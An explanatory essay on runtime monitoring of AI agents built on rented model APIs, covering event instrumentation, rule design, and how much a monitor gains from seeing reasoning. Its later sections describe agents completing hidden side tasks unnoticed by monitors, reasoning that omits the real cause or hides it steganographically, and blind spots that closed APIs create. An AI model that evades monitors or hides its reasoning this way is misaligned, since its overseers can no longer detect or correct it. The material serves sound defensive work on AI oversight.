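# Instrumenting AI agents for runtime monitoring, and what closed model APIs keep from the monitor

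## What happens in an agent run and who can see it

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses, step by step, which actions to take on a task. A customer service agent may read a complaint, look up the order, draft an answer and send it, in a sequence nobody fixed in advance. A runtime monitor is a program or person that examines these steps while the agent runs and can raise an alarm or stop the agent. The monitor depends on instrumentation, the code and access needed to turn the agent's steps into records it can read. The record of one step is called an event.

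Many organisations build agents on a model they rent from another company through an API (application programming interface), a channel through which one company's software sends requests to another's. The company that runs the model is the provider, and the organisation that builds or operates the agent is the deployer. Part of every such run takes place on machines the deployer does not control, so anyone who instruments an agent, or judges whether someone else has done it adequately, needs to know where each step happens.

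### The agent loop

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) lists the usual parts of an agent: a language model that decides what to do next, the history of earlier actions, a set of tools such as database queries and email, and often a longer-term memory. The harness is the software around the model that connects these parts. The model itself only produces text. Anthropic's guide for Claude developers, *How tool use works*, describes tool use as a contract in which the model emits a structured request naming a tool and its arguments, and other software carries out the operation and adds the result to the conversation.

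*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in detail for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles the model's input from standing instructions, a list of available tools, environment details such as the current folder, and the user's message. It sends this input to OpenAI's server, which arranges the pieces into a prompt and adds its own system message. If the model responds with a tool request, such as a command to list the files in a folder, the harness runs the command, appends the request and its output to the earlier input, and sends everything back to the model. The cycle repeats, possibly with hundreds of tool calls for one user message, until the model produces a message to the user with no tool request.

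Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives an example in which an agent is told to fix the failing tests in a file. In the first turn, the model requests a test run, and three tests fail. In the second, it requests the source file and the test file. In the third, it edits the source file and reruns the tests, and all three pass. The fourth turn contains only text, one line reporting that the bug is fixed and the tests pass. Someone who read only that line could not tell whether the agent had repaired the code or weakened the tests.

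A monitor needs to see the steps of a run and their order. Kaptein and colleagues define a run's execution path as its sequence of steps (model calls, tool calls and delegations to other agents), each with an input and an output. They report seeing paths that range from a handful of steps to thousands. The same agent may take different paths on the same task. Their central point is that the violations organisations worry about tend to lie in combinations of steps. A database read and an email are each harmless, but an email to an outsider just after a read of confidential records may be a leak.

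### Reasoning, memory, delegation and activations

The model reasons during the model call, after it receives the input and before it outputs a tool request. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes recent models as generating an explicit chain of thought before they answer. The raw reasoning is the full text of that chain of thought. The model can reason on more than one call in a run, and all of this reasoning happens on the provider's machines. The harness receives only what the provider chooses to return, in formats that differ between providers.

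Within a run, the model's working memory is its context, the input that the harness keeps resending as it grows. Every model has a limit on how much context it can take, so long runs need compaction, the replacement of older material by something shorter. In Anthropic's agent software, the harness has the older history summarised, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may not survive. Codex once worked in a similar way, but Bolin reports that it now sends the conversation to a special OpenAI endpoint, which returns a smaller set of items to continue from. Compaction can thus happen on either side of the API. In both cases the model no longer works from the original record, so a monitor may be wrong to assume that the model still has its first instructions in context.

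Agents can also keep notes that outlast the run, in files or a database. With Anthropic's memory tool, the deployer's application saves these notes. A write to memory is therefore an ordinary tool call, but it may affect a different run weeks later.

Some tools run on the model provider's servers instead of on the deployer's side. Anthropic runs web search, web page retrieval and code execution this way when a deployer enables them. The model may search, read the results and search again within a single request from the harness, and the deployer's software takes no part in this inner loop.

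An agent can delegate part of its task to a subagent, which starts its own run. In Anthropic's software, the subagent begins with a fresh conversation and passes only its final response back to the parent. A deployer can instrument both agents if it owns both, but another company's agent has its own harness and tools, and perhaps a model from a different provider. Kaptein and colleagues describe a bank that must keep its advisory and trading sides apart. An advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent, whose reply carries related information back to the advisory side. Neither agent has broken a rule by itself, and only someone who can see both agents' paths can detect the breach.

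Each model call in the loop also produces activations, the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes text. They exist on the hardware where the model runs, and only whoever runs the model can read them.

### The parties and their default views

The usual assumption is that whoever runs an agent can see its inputs and outputs. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes this assumption and adds that a company whose tool the agent uses sees only the requests to its own service. The paper uses "deployer" for both a company that serves a model to customers and a company that serves a finished agent. When the model is rented, these are often separate organisations that can see different things.

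The provider receives every input the harness sends, and its machines generate the raw reasoning and the activations. It knows about the deployer's tools only through the results the harness puts back into the context. It may also keep less data than it could. Chan and colleagues note that some cloud companies offered business customers language models without logging, though Google's version still kept logs for 72 hours. Bolin describes customers who have chosen to have OpenAI retain none of their data.

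The deployer has nearly the opposite view. It can record the inputs it builds, the tools it runs and their results, and its own memory store, but it sees only what the API returns from the model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which documents 30 widely used agents, describes this split in its case study of HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build agents on OpenAI models. It notes that the platform cannot anticipate every setting in which customers will use it, and that the deployer cannot inspect the behaviour of the underlying model. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent is different because one company controls the model and the harness and can also see the deployment. Few other companies are in that position. Almost all of the 30 agents rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, and the only other developers that run their own models are Chinese.

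An outside auditor or regulator begins with what companies publish, which is not much. Staufer and colleagues worked from public information and correspondence with developers, and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries in their index of 30 agents. They found documented third-party testing for three agents. Ten agents offered detailed action traces and visible reasoning, while six showed summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces. For many business products, the researchers could not establish whether anyone can monitor individual runs. They ran no experiments, so these figures measure documentation up to the end of 2025, and an agent may well keep better records than its maker has disclosed.

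More publication would solve only part of the problem. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a work on law and policy for AI agents, makes the hopeful observation that developers can design software agents, unlike human ones, to record their own activity automatically.

The same work acknowledges that visibility into agents remains limited, partly because they operate too fast and at too large a scale for traditional monitoring. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that many relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret, and so defines an audit as verification based on deep, secure access to non-public information. At present, companies grant such access at their own discretion. Apollo Research (2026) reports that several leading AI companies have voluntarily let some outside evaluators examine models before release.

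### Monitoring during the run and reading logs afterwards

Chan and colleagues distinguish real-time monitoring from activity logs, using a messaging service as an analogy. A moderation filter can delete a harmful message as soon as it appears without storing anything, while a chat log simply records every message for later study. Real-time monitoring suits clear rules that software can check immediately, such as a spending cap or a ban on certain tools. Investigators can use logs to trace a harm to its source and to find problems that only emerge over months or across many agents.

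A monitor can stop a step only if it receives the event before the step completes. Anthropic supports this with hooks, which are pieces of the deployer's code that the harness calls at fixed points in the loop. A hook that fires before a tool runs can block the call, and the model then receives the rejection as the tool's result. A hook on the deployer's machine cannot interrupt a search already running on the provider's servers.

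OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviews each interaction within 30 minutes of its completion and alerts staff to suspicious ones, according to IT Brief Australia, a technology news site. OpenAI says the monitor covered tens of millions of runs in five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none of the highest. Thirty minutes is quick for an investigation but too slow to stop a payment. OpenAI says shorter delays could eventually allow checks before an agent acts.

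### Opaque APIs and blind spots

In *MI9*, Wang, Singhal and colleagues at the bank Barclays (2025) propose a framework for supervising agents at runtime. It tracks tool calls, messages between agents, and what they call cognitive events, such as a change of goal or a read from memory. Ordinary system monitoring records database delays and calls between services, but misses these events. They concede in their conclusion that the framework depends on comprehensive instrumentation, and that agents that rely on opaque APIs may hide the steps it is designed to track, "creating potential blind spots".

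They did not measure how large the problem is, since they tested the framework on synthetic records that already contained the cognitive events. The warning is still sound as a design point, because a rule cannot fire on an event the monitor never receives.

An opaque API is an interface that returns a model's or agent's results but not the steps that led to them. A blind spot is a step that the monitor's rules depend on but for which it receives no usable record. Either can occur without the other. If the monitor's only rule is a cap on payments, an API that hides reasoning creates no blind spot, because checking payments doesn't require seeing the reasoning. A deployer can also create a blind spot without an opaque API, by forgetting to record its own memory writes.

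### A refund agent and its thirteen events

The rest of this discussion uses an invented case, in which an online shop has built a refund agent on a provider's model and runs the harness on its own machine. A customer writes that she has returned a faulty coffee machine and wants her 480 euros back. The agent looks up the order, searches the web for a recall notice, and asks a courier company's agent whether the parcel has come back. It then pays the refund, emails the customer, saves a note and closes the case. The harness makes four model calls, and the model reasons once in each. The shop wants its monitor to record thirteen events.

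| No. | Event | Machine on which it happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reasoning in the first model call | Provider's |
| 2 | Order lookup | Shop's |
| 3 | Reasoning in the second model call | Provider's |
| 4 | Web search for a recall notice | Provider's |
| 5 | Task sent to the courier's agent | Shop's |
| 6 | The courier's agent looks up the parcel with its own tool | Courier's |
| 7 | Reply from the courier's agent arrives | Shop's |
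| 8 | Compaction of the context | Provider's |
| 9 | Reasoning in the third model call | Provider's |
| 10 | Payment of 480 euros | Shop's |
| 11 | Email to the customer | Shop's |
| 12 | Write to memory | Shop's |
| 13 | Reasoning in the fourth model call, before the closing message | Provider's |

Six events happen on the shop's machine, six on the provider's and one on the courier's. The shop can record its own six without asking anybody. Whether it can see any of the other seven depends on what the provider and the courier send back, not just on where the event happens.

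Suppose the shop has a rule that the agent may pay only once the parcel is back. If the shop accepts the statement of the courier's agent, event 7 is enough to check the rule. If it wants evidence that the courier's agent consulted the tracking system, the check depends on event 6, which happens just before the 480-euro payment. The monitor can't see that lookup unless the courier supplies a record of it.

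## Deciding which events the monitor needs

Seven of the thirteen events in the refund case happen on other companies' machines, and the shop may have to negotiate for a record of them. It should do so only for events that a rule uses. The shop should therefore start with a failure it wants to catch, then work out a rule that would catch it, and then identify the events that rule uses.

### From a failure to a list of events

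*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) takes a method for this from safety engineering, System-Theoretic Process Analysis. Engineers in aviation use it to look for hazards in the way parts interact, since a system can fail even when every part works. The paper applies it to a calendar agent with tools for listing events, changing an event and sending email. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at noon, when she already has a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in its email to her colleagues, even though nobody has attacked it and every tool works correctly.

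The analyst first lists the people affected and what each of them values, then turns each value into a possible loss. For example, a leak is a loss to the user, who values privacy, and a late update is a loss to the other attendees, who value prompt notice. Next the analyst asks which agent behaviour could cause each loss and writes a requirement against it, such as keeping private information out of notification emails. Software can't check a requirement that vague, so Doshi and colleagues refine it into a specification: an event's details are private from anyone not attending, anything derived from private data is also private, and no email may contain data that is private from its recipient. A second specification says that one email to every attendee must directly follow each change to an event.

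The two specifications need different records. A monitor can check the second from the order of the tool calls and the attendee list. For the privacy rule, it also needs a label on each piece of data and must know whether the email's text derives from labelled data, which happens inside the model. A deployer can avoid the problem by using only the order of tool calls and blocking every email that follows a calendar lookup, but then the agent can hardly notify anyone. Doshi and colleagues mention two milder options, hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes and asking the user to confirm. They also want tools to declare labels for what they can do, how confidential their data is and how far to trust their output. So far they have checked the idea in a formal model of short runs, where the analysis found leaks without the rules and none with them, but they have not reported results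 from a running agent.

One possible loss is that the refund agent pays back 480 euros for a coffee machine the customer never returns. The shop guards against this with a rule that the agent must not pay until the parcel arrives. The rule does not depend on the model's reasoning or the web search.

### MI9's three classes of event

MI9, by Wang and colleagues, provides a vocabulary for such lists, with three classes of event. Cognitive events cover internal reasoning and changes of state, such as `goal.set` and `memory.read`. Action events are operations on the outside world, such as tool calls (`tool.invoke`). Coordination events involve other agents or people, such as starting a subagent (`subagent.spawn`) or handing a matter to a person (`human.escalate`). Each record also carries the agent's identity, its risk tier and the policies that apply to it, and organisations can add their own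 event types.

These classes describe an event's role in a run, not who can record it. MI9 counts a memory read as cognitive, but if the shop hosts the memory, the read is an ordinary tool call on the shop's machine, and the shop can record it. The shop can also record the start of a subagent if its own harness starts it. A change of goal is much harder to record. Unless the agent's software includes a step for writing the goal down, the change happens in the model's reasoning on the provider's machine, if it happens as a distinct step at all.

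When deciding what to instrument, it is more useful to separate action records from everything else the monitor might receive. Action records are the tool calls, messages, approvals and memory operations, with their arguments and results, that a deployer can collect from its own software. MI9 assumes only that action events are available, and Wang and colleagues say that how much more it receives depends on the agent framework. It is best to check separately for each rule whether it can run on action records alone.

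### A transfer that needs a manager's approval

In the workshop version of their paper, Wang and colleagues define a rule by a triggering event, a required sequence of events and a time limit. Their example is a bank transfer that needs a manager's approval within 60 seconds. MI9 turns each rule into a finite-state machine, a program that moves between a fixed set of states only when a specified event arrives or the time limit expires.

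The machine starts in an idle state and ignores everything except a `tool.invoke` event for a bank transfer. Suppose the agent requests one at 10:00:00. The machine moves to a pending-approval state and starts a timer. If an approval event from someone with a manager's role arrives at 10:00:41, the machine moves to its accepting state and the rule is satisfied. An approval from a junior clerk changes nothing. If no manager has approved the transfer by 10:01:00, the machine can report a violation, which goes to the deployer's escalation procedure.

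The monitor needs only action records to check this rule, not the agent's reasons for paying. The transfer request passes through the harness, and the approval passes through the deployer's own approval system.

The records need the tool's name, the time, the approver's role, and a field that ties each approval to a particular transfer. MI9 keeps its state machines per agent, so if one agent requests two transfers within a minute, the published example leaves unclear which one the approval covers. The harness must also hold the money while approval is pending, because otherwise the alarm goes off a minute after the transfer.

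An approval can also become outdated. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that a run can follow its rules and still carry an approval that "the case has outgrown". For example, a manager may approve a full refund of 480 euros, after which the customer agrees to keep the coffee machine for a discount of 100. The paper's remedy is to compare the approval with the current state of the case just before the action goes out. The monitor therefore needs to know what the manager approved and when, but the shop still has all of this information in its own systems.

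If the manager approves in time but the record is lost or badly delayed, the machine registers no approval and reports a violation that never happened. So this rule is an exception to Wang and colleagues' claim that events arriving too late for their buffer can cause missed violations but never false alarms.

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence for rules about the order of actions than MI9's simulated logs do. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, they tested a system called Agent-C on running agents in simulated retail and airline customer service. Before each tool call takes effect, Agent-C checks whether the call would break a written rule, given the run so far. If it would, Agent-C makes the model generate another call. One rule requires the agent to identify the customer before it opens an order. Another requires a refund to go to the original payment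 method or to an existing gift card.

In one scripted case, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded the refund on PayPal. Claude Sonnet 4.5, running without Agent-C, tried to comply, although its instructions contained the policy. The history of tool calls may not include the original payment method, so Agent-C looks it up in the shop's data. A monitor for this rule therefore needs read access to the order system as well as its event records.

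With Agent-C, the share of runs that conformed to the rules rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The 100% is expected, since the checker rejects any call that breaks a rule. The agents also completed slightly more tasks within the rules, up from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. Agent-C did this using tool calls, their results and the state of the tools, without the model's reasoning.

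### Rules that need the path so far

To check the approval rule, the monitor has to remember one earlier event. For other rules it has to remember more, and Kaptein and colleagues give a general form for all of them. They write a policy as a function π(A, P, s, Σ), where A is the agent's identity and registered details, P is its path so far, s is its proposed next step, and Σ is a record shared across all the organisation's agents. The function returns a number from 0 to 1, which they interpret as the probability that the step would break the policy.

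Ordinary access control is the special case that depends only on the agent and the type of step. It can allow or forbid an agent to send email, but it can't make the ban apply only after a confidential read, because that condition depends on P.

Three of the paper's eight example policies need only the agent's registered details or the time of day, so the deployer can check them before the run starts. They test whether the agent's definition has changed since registration, whether its documentation is complete and whether it is running within permitted hours. The other five need the path. One scores an outgoing message by the most sensitive data the agent has accessed. If the agent has read data at level 3 on a sensitivity scale of 0 to 4, any external message scores 0.75, and if it has read nothing sensitive, the message scores 0. Another policy enforces an information barrier like the bank's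 and needs Σ as well as the path.

Kaptein and colleagues combine the scores of several policies by multiplying the chances that each one holds and subtracting the product from 1. A step that scores 0.75 on one policy and 0.2 on another gets 1 − 0.25 × 0.8, or 0.8. This is the probability of at least one violation only if the policies fail independently, which seems unlikely when two of them react to the same confidential file. Kaptein and colleagues concede that current scores are closer to ratings of severity than to tested probabilities. The paper contains no experiments, so its case for path-based rules rests on the logic of its examples, which is sound.

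For most rules, the monitor can keep a short list of running values instead of storing and rereading the whole path. These values might include the highest sensitivity reached, whether anyone has approved and how many steps the agent has taken. For the refund agent, one value would be whether the courier has confirmed the return. The monitor updates the list after each step and checks it before the next.

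The monitor must still receive every step that could change one of those values, and the effect of a missing record depends on the kind of rule. If a rule requires an earlier event, such as an approval, a missing record of that event causes a false alarm, which somebody will probably investigate. If a rule forbids an action after an earlier event, such as a confidential read, the monitor raises no alarm and the leak goes through. A deployer with limited time should first make sure the monitor receives the records needed for the second kind of rule.

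*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) tests this second kind of rule. The deployer lists pairs of action types that may not both occur in one session, such as reading confidential documents and sending external messages, and software outside the model checks each request against what the agent has already done. On AgentDojo, a set of tasks used to test agents against planted instructions, the rate of data theft fell from 75–100% to zero in all four task areas. Muruaga inserted the malicious call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, so the result doesn't depend on whether a given model would have followed the planted instructions. The guarantee covers only the combinations on the deployer's list.

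*SARC* (2026), a rival framework, treats the path-based account as largely complementary to its own. It also specifies where in the loop to evaluate each kind of rule, with hard limits checked before the action.

### A review when the goal changes

MI9's other main kind of rule concerns permissions. Wang and colleagues ask whether an agent should keep its database access after its goal shifts from data analysis to system configuration. When a `goal.set` event occurs, their monitor compares the agent's permissions with the new goal and withdraws those that no longer fit. By default, it refuses any goal change that would put the agent in a higher risk tier.

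All of this depends on the `goal.set` event. If the model forms a new goal in its reasoning and the API returns none of that reasoning, no event arrives and the review never starts. When the agent then queries the database, the query looks proper because the recorded goal still permits it. The monitor records the action completely but links it to the wrong goal.

The monitor may not be able to work out the agent's goal from its actions. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011) studies the same problem for human employees. For example, a hospital physician sends a patient's X-ray to a private practice he owns. Hospital policy allows this for treatment, but he may have done it for the fee, and an auditor sees only that he sent the file.

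They define purpose in terms of planning. An action is for a purpose if it belongs to a best plan for achieving that purpose and the plan would achieve less without it. The auditor models the physician's options and computes which plans would have served treatment best. If none of them includes the referral, the referral was not for treatment, and the auditor has proved a violation. If one of them does include it, the auditor still can't confirm that the referral was for treatment, because it may also serve profit.

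Even ruling out a purpose requires an accurate model of the agent's options and an agent that plans rationally. An agent that makes a pointless query by mistake may look the same as one that has changed its goal. In the refund case, an agent that had started collecting customers' addresses would do so through order lookups, which are also part of its proper job. A hundred lookups for one refund would reveal the collecting, but one extra lookup probably would not.

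Recording the goal assigned to the agent isn't quite enough either, because the model may be pursuing a different one. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports a stock-trading simulation in which the researchers replaced the goal in the model's standing instructions partway through and left the earlier context in place. Recent models generally resisted drifting from their goals in the original version of the simulation, but remained susceptible when the earlier context showed the opposite goal being pursued. A harness that logged the new instructions as `goal.set` could thus record the assignment correctly but be wrong about what the model was pursuing.

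A more practical rule is to check whether each action fits a declared task, rather than whether the agent's goal has changed. The monitor can do this from action records. In Muruaga's system, whoever starts the session declares in advance the task's objective, the permitted resources and types of action, and any resources that are off limits. The model has no input into this declaration. In Muruaga's tests, this approach cut successful destructive attacks from 38.6% to 4.0% and manipulation from 90.5% to 12.1%. The full system also reduced agents' completion of legitimate tasks by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another. An attack that uses only actions the task requires will still pass the check.

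The remaining choice is who may declare the task. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) accepts three trusted sources (the organisation's policies, the agent's assigned role, and the developer's instructions and configuration) and excludes the user, whose aims may be mistaken or malicious. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) gives more weight to the user's current request, and would refuse a tool call that the agent has standing permission to make but the request doesn't call for. The shop can combine these ideas by letting the customer's message narrow, but never widen, what the agent may do. A request to return a coffee machine would then give the agent access only to that customer's order.

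MI9 also compares an agent's behaviour, such as how often it uses each tool, with its usual behaviour under the same goal. Wang and colleagues give the example of a compliance agent that raises fewer and fewer alerts while its stated goal stays the same. They treat such deviations as reasons to look more closely rather than as violations, which seems right. The counts come from action records, but the baseline again depends on the goal label, so a wrong label gives the wrong baseline.

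### How far MI9's evaluation goes

Wang and colleagues tested MI9 on 1,033 synthetic scenarios and report that it detected 99.81% of violations. They compared it with two set-ups that used Open Policy Agent, an open-source program for evaluating rules. The set-up built on OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, detected 93.98%, and the one built on LangSmith, a commercial tracing service for agents, detected 68.52%.

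No agent ran in these tests. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote logs of what an agent might have done, and a language model also computed the scores by following written rules. Wang and colleagues give a fair reason for using synthetic data: some failures are rare and hard to isolate in real logs, and simulation lets researchers produce them on demand and repeat the test. They also say the framework still needs validation in live use. But the goal changes were already written into the logs, so the test skips the hardest part, which is getting a record of those changes from a real agent.

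The comparison also favours MI9 by design, because both baselines were configured without the cognitive events. Wang and colleagues attribute LangSmith's low score to this gap, saying that most violations originate in such events. Their figures fit that explanation badly, because the OpenTelemetry baseline lacked the cognitive events too and still found almost 94% of the violations. Violations may well begin in the model's reasoning, but in these scenarios a monitor could apparently catch nearly all of them without a record of that reasoning. MI9's extra events and its rules together account for at most the remaining 5.83 percentage points. The gap of about 25 points between the two baselines must have some other cause.

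One of the secondary scores has a similar problem. "Causal chain clarity" is the share of detected violations with a complete trace, and a trace counts as complete only if it includes the agent's reasoning. MI9 scores 0.822, against 0.448 and 0.348 for the other systems, as expected given that only MI9 received cognitive events. The false positive rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of detections, so it doesn't measure the chance that MI9 would interrupt a run with no violations. MI9 stopped only about 58% of attempted violations before completion, which is much lower than its detection rate and arguably matters more for a payment.

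The mix of scenarios also limits the evaluation. Of the 1,033 scenarios, 362 were benign and only 9 were privilege escalation, the failure that the review of permissions is meant to prevent. Another 111 were data poisoning, although the paper puts data harms outside its scope. Goal drift and coordination failures between agents are within its scope, but neither has a category in the breakdown. The evaluation is a reasonable check that MI9's rules fire when the events they need are in the log. It is weak evidence that a deployer needs cognitive events for most failures, and almost no evidence of how well the goal rule works.

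### Failures, rules and required events

The table applies the same reasoning to failures that a deployer such as the shop might want to catch. "Action records" include records from the deployer's own memory store and approval system.

| Failure | Rule | Events and data needed | Are action records alone enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment without approval | A manager must approve within 60 seconds, before the money leaves | Payment request; approval with role, time, amount and payment reference | Yes |
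| Refund to the wrong account | Refund only to the original payment method or an existing gift card | Refund request; payment method stored with the order | Yes, with access to the order system |
| Refund for goods never returned | Pay only after the courier confirms the return | Courier's reply; payment | Yes, if the shop trusts the reply; otherwise it needs the courier's own record |
| Confidential data sent outside | No external message after a confidential read | Every data read, with a sensitivity label; every outgoing message, with its recipient | Yes, for this strict rule; no, if the rule allows messages that don't draw on the data |
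| Breach of a barrier between two agents | No exchange between agents on opposite sides once one has read restricted data | Reads, messages and delegations of both agents | Yes, but only with records from both |
| Action unrelated to the task | Every action must fit the task declared at the start | Task declaration; every action and the resource it touches | Yes, with the declaration |
| Permissions that outlast the goal | Review permissions whenever the goal changes | Every change of goal; current permissions | No |
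| Gradual change of behaviour under one goal | Compare tool use with the baseline for that goal | Tool calls over many runs; the goal of each run | No, unless a reliable goal label accompanies each run |

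## How much a monitor gains from seeing the reasoning

Two of the eight failures in the table depend on the agent's goal, which the records of its actions may not reveal. The obvious place to look for the goal is the model's reasoning. Reasoning might help with the other failures too. For example, a monitor that can read why an agent is about to pay may notice a problem that the payment request doesn't show.

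A monitor may see only the agent's actions and outputs, or it may also receive a summary of the reasoning, the raw reasoning or the model's activations. The deployer should know how much reasoning or activations would improve its monitor before asking the provider for them.

### How OpenAI measures monitorability

The main set of tests for this question comes from *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, December 2025). Monitorability is how well a monitor can use the material it receives to predict a property of a model's behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the most capable model the company has broadly released, describes the tests and repeats them on that model. In each test, an agent performs a task, and a second model, acting as the monitor, answers a question about what the agent did. The researchers then compare the monitor's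 answer with a grader's label.

In an intervention test, researchers change the agent's surroundings, for example by adding a hint to a question, and the monitor has to determine whether the change influenced the answer. A single run can't show whether it did, because the model might have chosen the hinted answer anyway. Suppose a model picks answer B in 20 runs out of 100 without the hint and in 80 out of 100 with it. The hint then accounts for about 60 of the 80 B answers, but the researchers can't tell which 60. They therefore score the monitor over many runs of the same question.

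In a process test, the monitor has to identify the steps a model took to solve a task with only a few valid solutions, such as a maths problem that requires particular theorems. In an outcome-property test, the monitor has to predict a feature of the result that researchers can measure directly, such as whether an agent cheated on a coding task. Outcome-property tests come closest to a deployer's situation, because they can measure how well the monitor detects misbehaviour. Intervention and process tests mostly measure how complete a model's explanations are.

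OpenAI reports the results in a metric called g-mean². *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), which uses the same metric, defines it as a simple product:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of cheating runs (or runs with another target property) that the monitor flags. The true negative rate is the share of honest runs that it doesn't flag. A monitor that flags 80% of cheating runs and passes 90% of honest ones scores 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. A monitor that flags every run scores zero, and one that flags half of all runs at random scores 0.25. The metric gives both kinds of error equal weight, which a deployer may not want. A monitor that flags 90% of cheating runs and passes 80% of honest ones also scores 0.72, but it raises twice as many false alarms.

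OpenAI gave its monitor, GPT-5.6 Sol, three views of the agent's work. An action-only monitor reads the inputs, the tool calls and their results, and the final output. A reasoning-only monitor reads the inputs and the raw reasoning. A full-context monitor reads all of these. Monitors that could read the reasoning, with or without the actions, did substantially better than action-only monitors, and scores generally rose as the reasoning got longer. Guan and colleagues found the same in 2025. OpenAI plots the scores against reasoning length, so the gap has no single value.

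This average probably overstates the gain for a deployer whose rules are about payments and emails. In some of the tests, the agent's only action is to answer a question, which gives an action-only monitor very little to work with. OpenAI says that for many severe kinds of misbehaviour, highly destructive actions are incriminating enough for an action-only monitor to flag. It sees the need for reasoning mainly in subtle cases, where a harmful step looks like an honest mistake or ordinary work.

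### Catching a hidden side task

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published catch rates in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026). Each agent had a main task, such as looking up an election result on Wikipedia, and a side task, such as installing a package with a known security flaw, which it had to complete without alerting a monitor. METR combined six main tasks with nine side tasks. The monitor read a transcript without the side-task instructions and gave a probability that the agent was pursuing something other than the main task. METR set each monitor's alarm threshold so that it flagged 5% of innocent runs.

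Monitors that could see the GPT-5 agent's raw reasoning caught an average of 80% of the runs in which it completed the side task, compared with 52% for monitors that couldn't. METR originally reported a gap of more than 50 percentage points and corrected it to 28 in July 2026, so the larger number may appear in older accounts.

Monitors' misses help to explain why seeing the agent's reasoning improves detection. As the monitor, GPT-5 tended to miss runs in which the agent could do most of the side task in its reasoning and then only had to write a number or a few words in a notes file. In another run, OpenAI's o3-pro had to extract a secret from a small model while also copying a set phrase into a file. It tried the phrase on the small model as a password guess, then wrote it down as a "candidate" password. Every monitor gave this run a low suspicion score. The record of the agent's actions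 was complete, but each action had an innocent explanation.

METR describes the work as early, and the figures are rough. Each alarm threshold is based on about 120 innocent runs, so its position depends on about six of them. At OpenAI's request, only OpenAI models monitored the GPT-5 runs with visible reasoning, so the two averages may not cover the same monitors. The agents also seldom made much effort to hide what they were doing. A 5% false alarm rate would be hard to manage in practice, since a shop with 1,000 honest refunds a day would have to investigate 50 of them.

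### Summaries in place of raw reasoning

METR also ran the experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the agent, but had only summaries of its reasoning. Monitors caught 72% of the agent's successful side tasks without the summaries and 78% with them, a gain of 6 points. The gain from seeing GPT-5's raw reasoning was 28 points.

Raw reasoning cut the share of missed runs by more than half for GPT-5, from 48% to 20%, while summaries cut it by about a fifth for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 28% to 22%. METR suggests as one explanation that summaries lose most of the useful signal. It also points out that its monitors caught Claude very often even without any reasoning, which left less to gain, but that can't easily account for such a large difference in the proportional reductions. METR warns against comparing the results directly because the agents were different models and the analysis included different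 sets of runs. The runs that monitors missed with Claude may have been harder to catch.

An experiment could settle whether summaries are adequate for monitoring by giving the same monitor the same runs twice, once with raw reasoning and once with summaries. Any provider that produces both texts could run this experiment, but there seems to be no published one. Without it, the claim that summaries are inadequate is plausible but unproven.

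A monitor that sees only summaries of the reasoning probably loses some useful information. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that Claude's displayed summaries are about a fifth as long as the underlying reasoning and sometimes present a hedged recollection as a definite value. Suppose the refund agent reasons for two pages about the coffee machine and writes in one sentence that the courier hasn't confirmed the return but the customer sounds upset, so it will pay anyway. A summary could accurately report the agent's main considerations and still leave out that sentence, which the monitor needs.

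Summaries may also be missing. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, evaluated GPT-6 Astra before release, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing on long simulated cyberattacks. AISI had intended to rely on them for its own monitoring. A deployer should count how many summaries it receives before it writes a rule that uses them.

### Reasoning that leaves out the cause

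The main objection to monitoring raw reasoning is that the text may not reflect what drives the action. Researchers call reasoning faithful if it matches the computation that produced the answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways reasoning can be unfaithful. The model may settle on an answer first and then write a justification for it. It may need the extra computation that comes with writing, but produce words that don't correspond to that computation. Or it may encode its real reasoning in text that looks like something else (steganography).

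A common test is to plant a misleading hint in a question and see whether a model that follows the hint also mentions it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) did this with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so the researchers could read the full reasoning. In 11.8% of the cases in which the hint influenced the model, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged it. A monitor that read only the answers would have missed the acknowledgment in 55.4% of the cases in which the reasoning contained one, and in more than 90% for two of the models. In only 0.5% of cases did the answer acknowledge the hint when the reasoning did not.

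It is relatively easy for a model to mention a hint that is stated openly in the question. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) compared explicit and implicit nudges in cases where the nudge had changed the model's behaviour. Five monitor set-ups, built from different models and prompts, read the reasoning, and a nudge counted as detected if any of the five found its influence. They detected 88% of explicit nudges in one setting and 62% in another, compared with 27% and 21% of implicit nudges. Changing the monitor made little difference, which suggests that the evidence wasn't in the text. The refund agent is more likely to meet implicit influences, such as a customer's angry tone, than a sentence telling it which answer to give.

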